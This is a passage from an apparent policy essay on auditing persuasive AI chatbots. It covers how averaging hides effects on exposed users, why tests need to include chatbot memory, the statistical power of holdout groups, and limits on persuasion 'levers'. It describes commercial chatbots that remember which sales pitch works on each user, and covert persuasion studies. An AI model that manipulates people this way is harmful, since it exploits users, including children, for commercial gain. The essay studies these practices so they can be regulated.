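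The proposed Digital Fairness Act includes a general ban on conduct that undermines compliance with its new rules. This could help against deliberate splitting, but only where one of those rules limits the practice.

### Averaging over people who were never exposed

Imagine that a chatbot with 50 million users adds a companion feature, which 1 million of them use. The feature raises the share of those people who buy a subscription by 5 percentage points, which adds 50,000 subscribers. Averaged over all 50 million users, the increase is only 0.1 points. The company would therefore pass a test that allowed an average increase of 1 point, even though the increase among people who use the feature is five times that limit.

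Reporting results for the most exposed users solves this, but not if the company compares them with light users, because heavy users may have been lonelier or keener to subscribe from the start. The company should first randomly assign people to have the feature or not, then compare the two groups among people whose earlier behavior suggested they would use it heavily. Velez and colleagues used a similar method to look for larger effects among people who gave their covert chatbot more openings.

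The proposed rules on profiling apply when a trader knows with reasonable certainty that someone is a minor, but they don't require traders to process extra personal data to find out. This protects privacy, though it may leave a company without the ages it needs to measure pressure on children separately.

### Testing one conversation when the product remembers many

A developer could test a chatbot with strangers in a single session, then release it with a memory of every conversation. *The Persuasion Pipeline* (Kopp, 2026), a report for the Center for Digital Democracy, an American advocacy group, describes commercial systems that store what worked on a user and apply it in later sessions. Seven of the nine companies in its survey were confirmed or likely to be placing advertisements in AI chats, using chats to target advertisements elsewhere, or both. Automated advertising systems also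 determine whom advertisements reach and how often. Kopp argues that limits on any single layer of this system don't keep commercial influence away from children. The report is better evidence of what companies can do than of how much these systems persuade people.

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, some effects appeared only with a month of repeated contact, so a short test would have missed them. Giving the chatbot memory didn't detectably increase its appeal, but commercial memory that records which sales pitch works on each person might have more effect. Tests of products that have memory should therefore include it.

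The most direct check is to keep a randomly chosen group free of the influence for several months. They could still use the same chatbot, but without advertisements or without memory, depending on which influence the auditor wants to measure. New users make the best comparison because the influence may already have changed long-term users.

This check can detect smaller effects when a company has more users. If a company with 50 million users kept 1% of them free of the influence, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 0.2 percentage points in an outcome it already records, such as whether people bought a product (assuming about half of them did). The hypothetical news feed in the earlier comparison had an average effect of 0.03 points across all its users, so even this test would probably miss it. A new company with 20,000 users, split evenly, could reliably detect only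 effects of about 2 points or more.

Opinions cost more to measure than purchases because someone has to ask people about them. Surveying 100,000 people in each of two groups at $2 a response would cost $400,000 and would reliably detect an effect of about 0.6 percentage points. The company would also lose some revenue from the group that sees no advertisements. Only large platforms can afford this, so it makes sense to require such tests only above a certain number of users.

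### Limits on levers and on the total

Regulators need to limit both the total score and the score on each lever, because a company that faces only a total limit can offset heavy pressure on one lever with light pressure on others, while one that faces only separate limits can push moderately hard with all five. Suppose the limits are 7 out of 10 on each lever and 25 out of 50 overall, though these numbers are as arbitrary as the weights in any index. The loud chatbot in the earlier comparison exceeds the separate limits with 9 for tone and 8 for authority, but its total is only 21. A system that scores 6 on every lever stays within all five separate limits but exceeds the overall limit with a total of 30.

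These limits would also restrict lawful speech. The gentle news feed scores 9 for reach, so it would break the separate limit on reach just for being popular, as would a national newspaper or a public health service during an epidemic. A limit on the total number of minds changed would restrict truthful campaigns too. The DSA is a better model for reach because it places extra duties on services with large audiences without making them illegal.

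Limits on tone are also risky because manipulative cues are hard to label consistently, as the DeepMind study found, and a regulator that punished frightening language could silence people who have frightening but true things to report. Limits on frequency interfere less with what people can say. A cap on unsolicited notifications doesn't ban any message, and people who want more notifications can ask for them.
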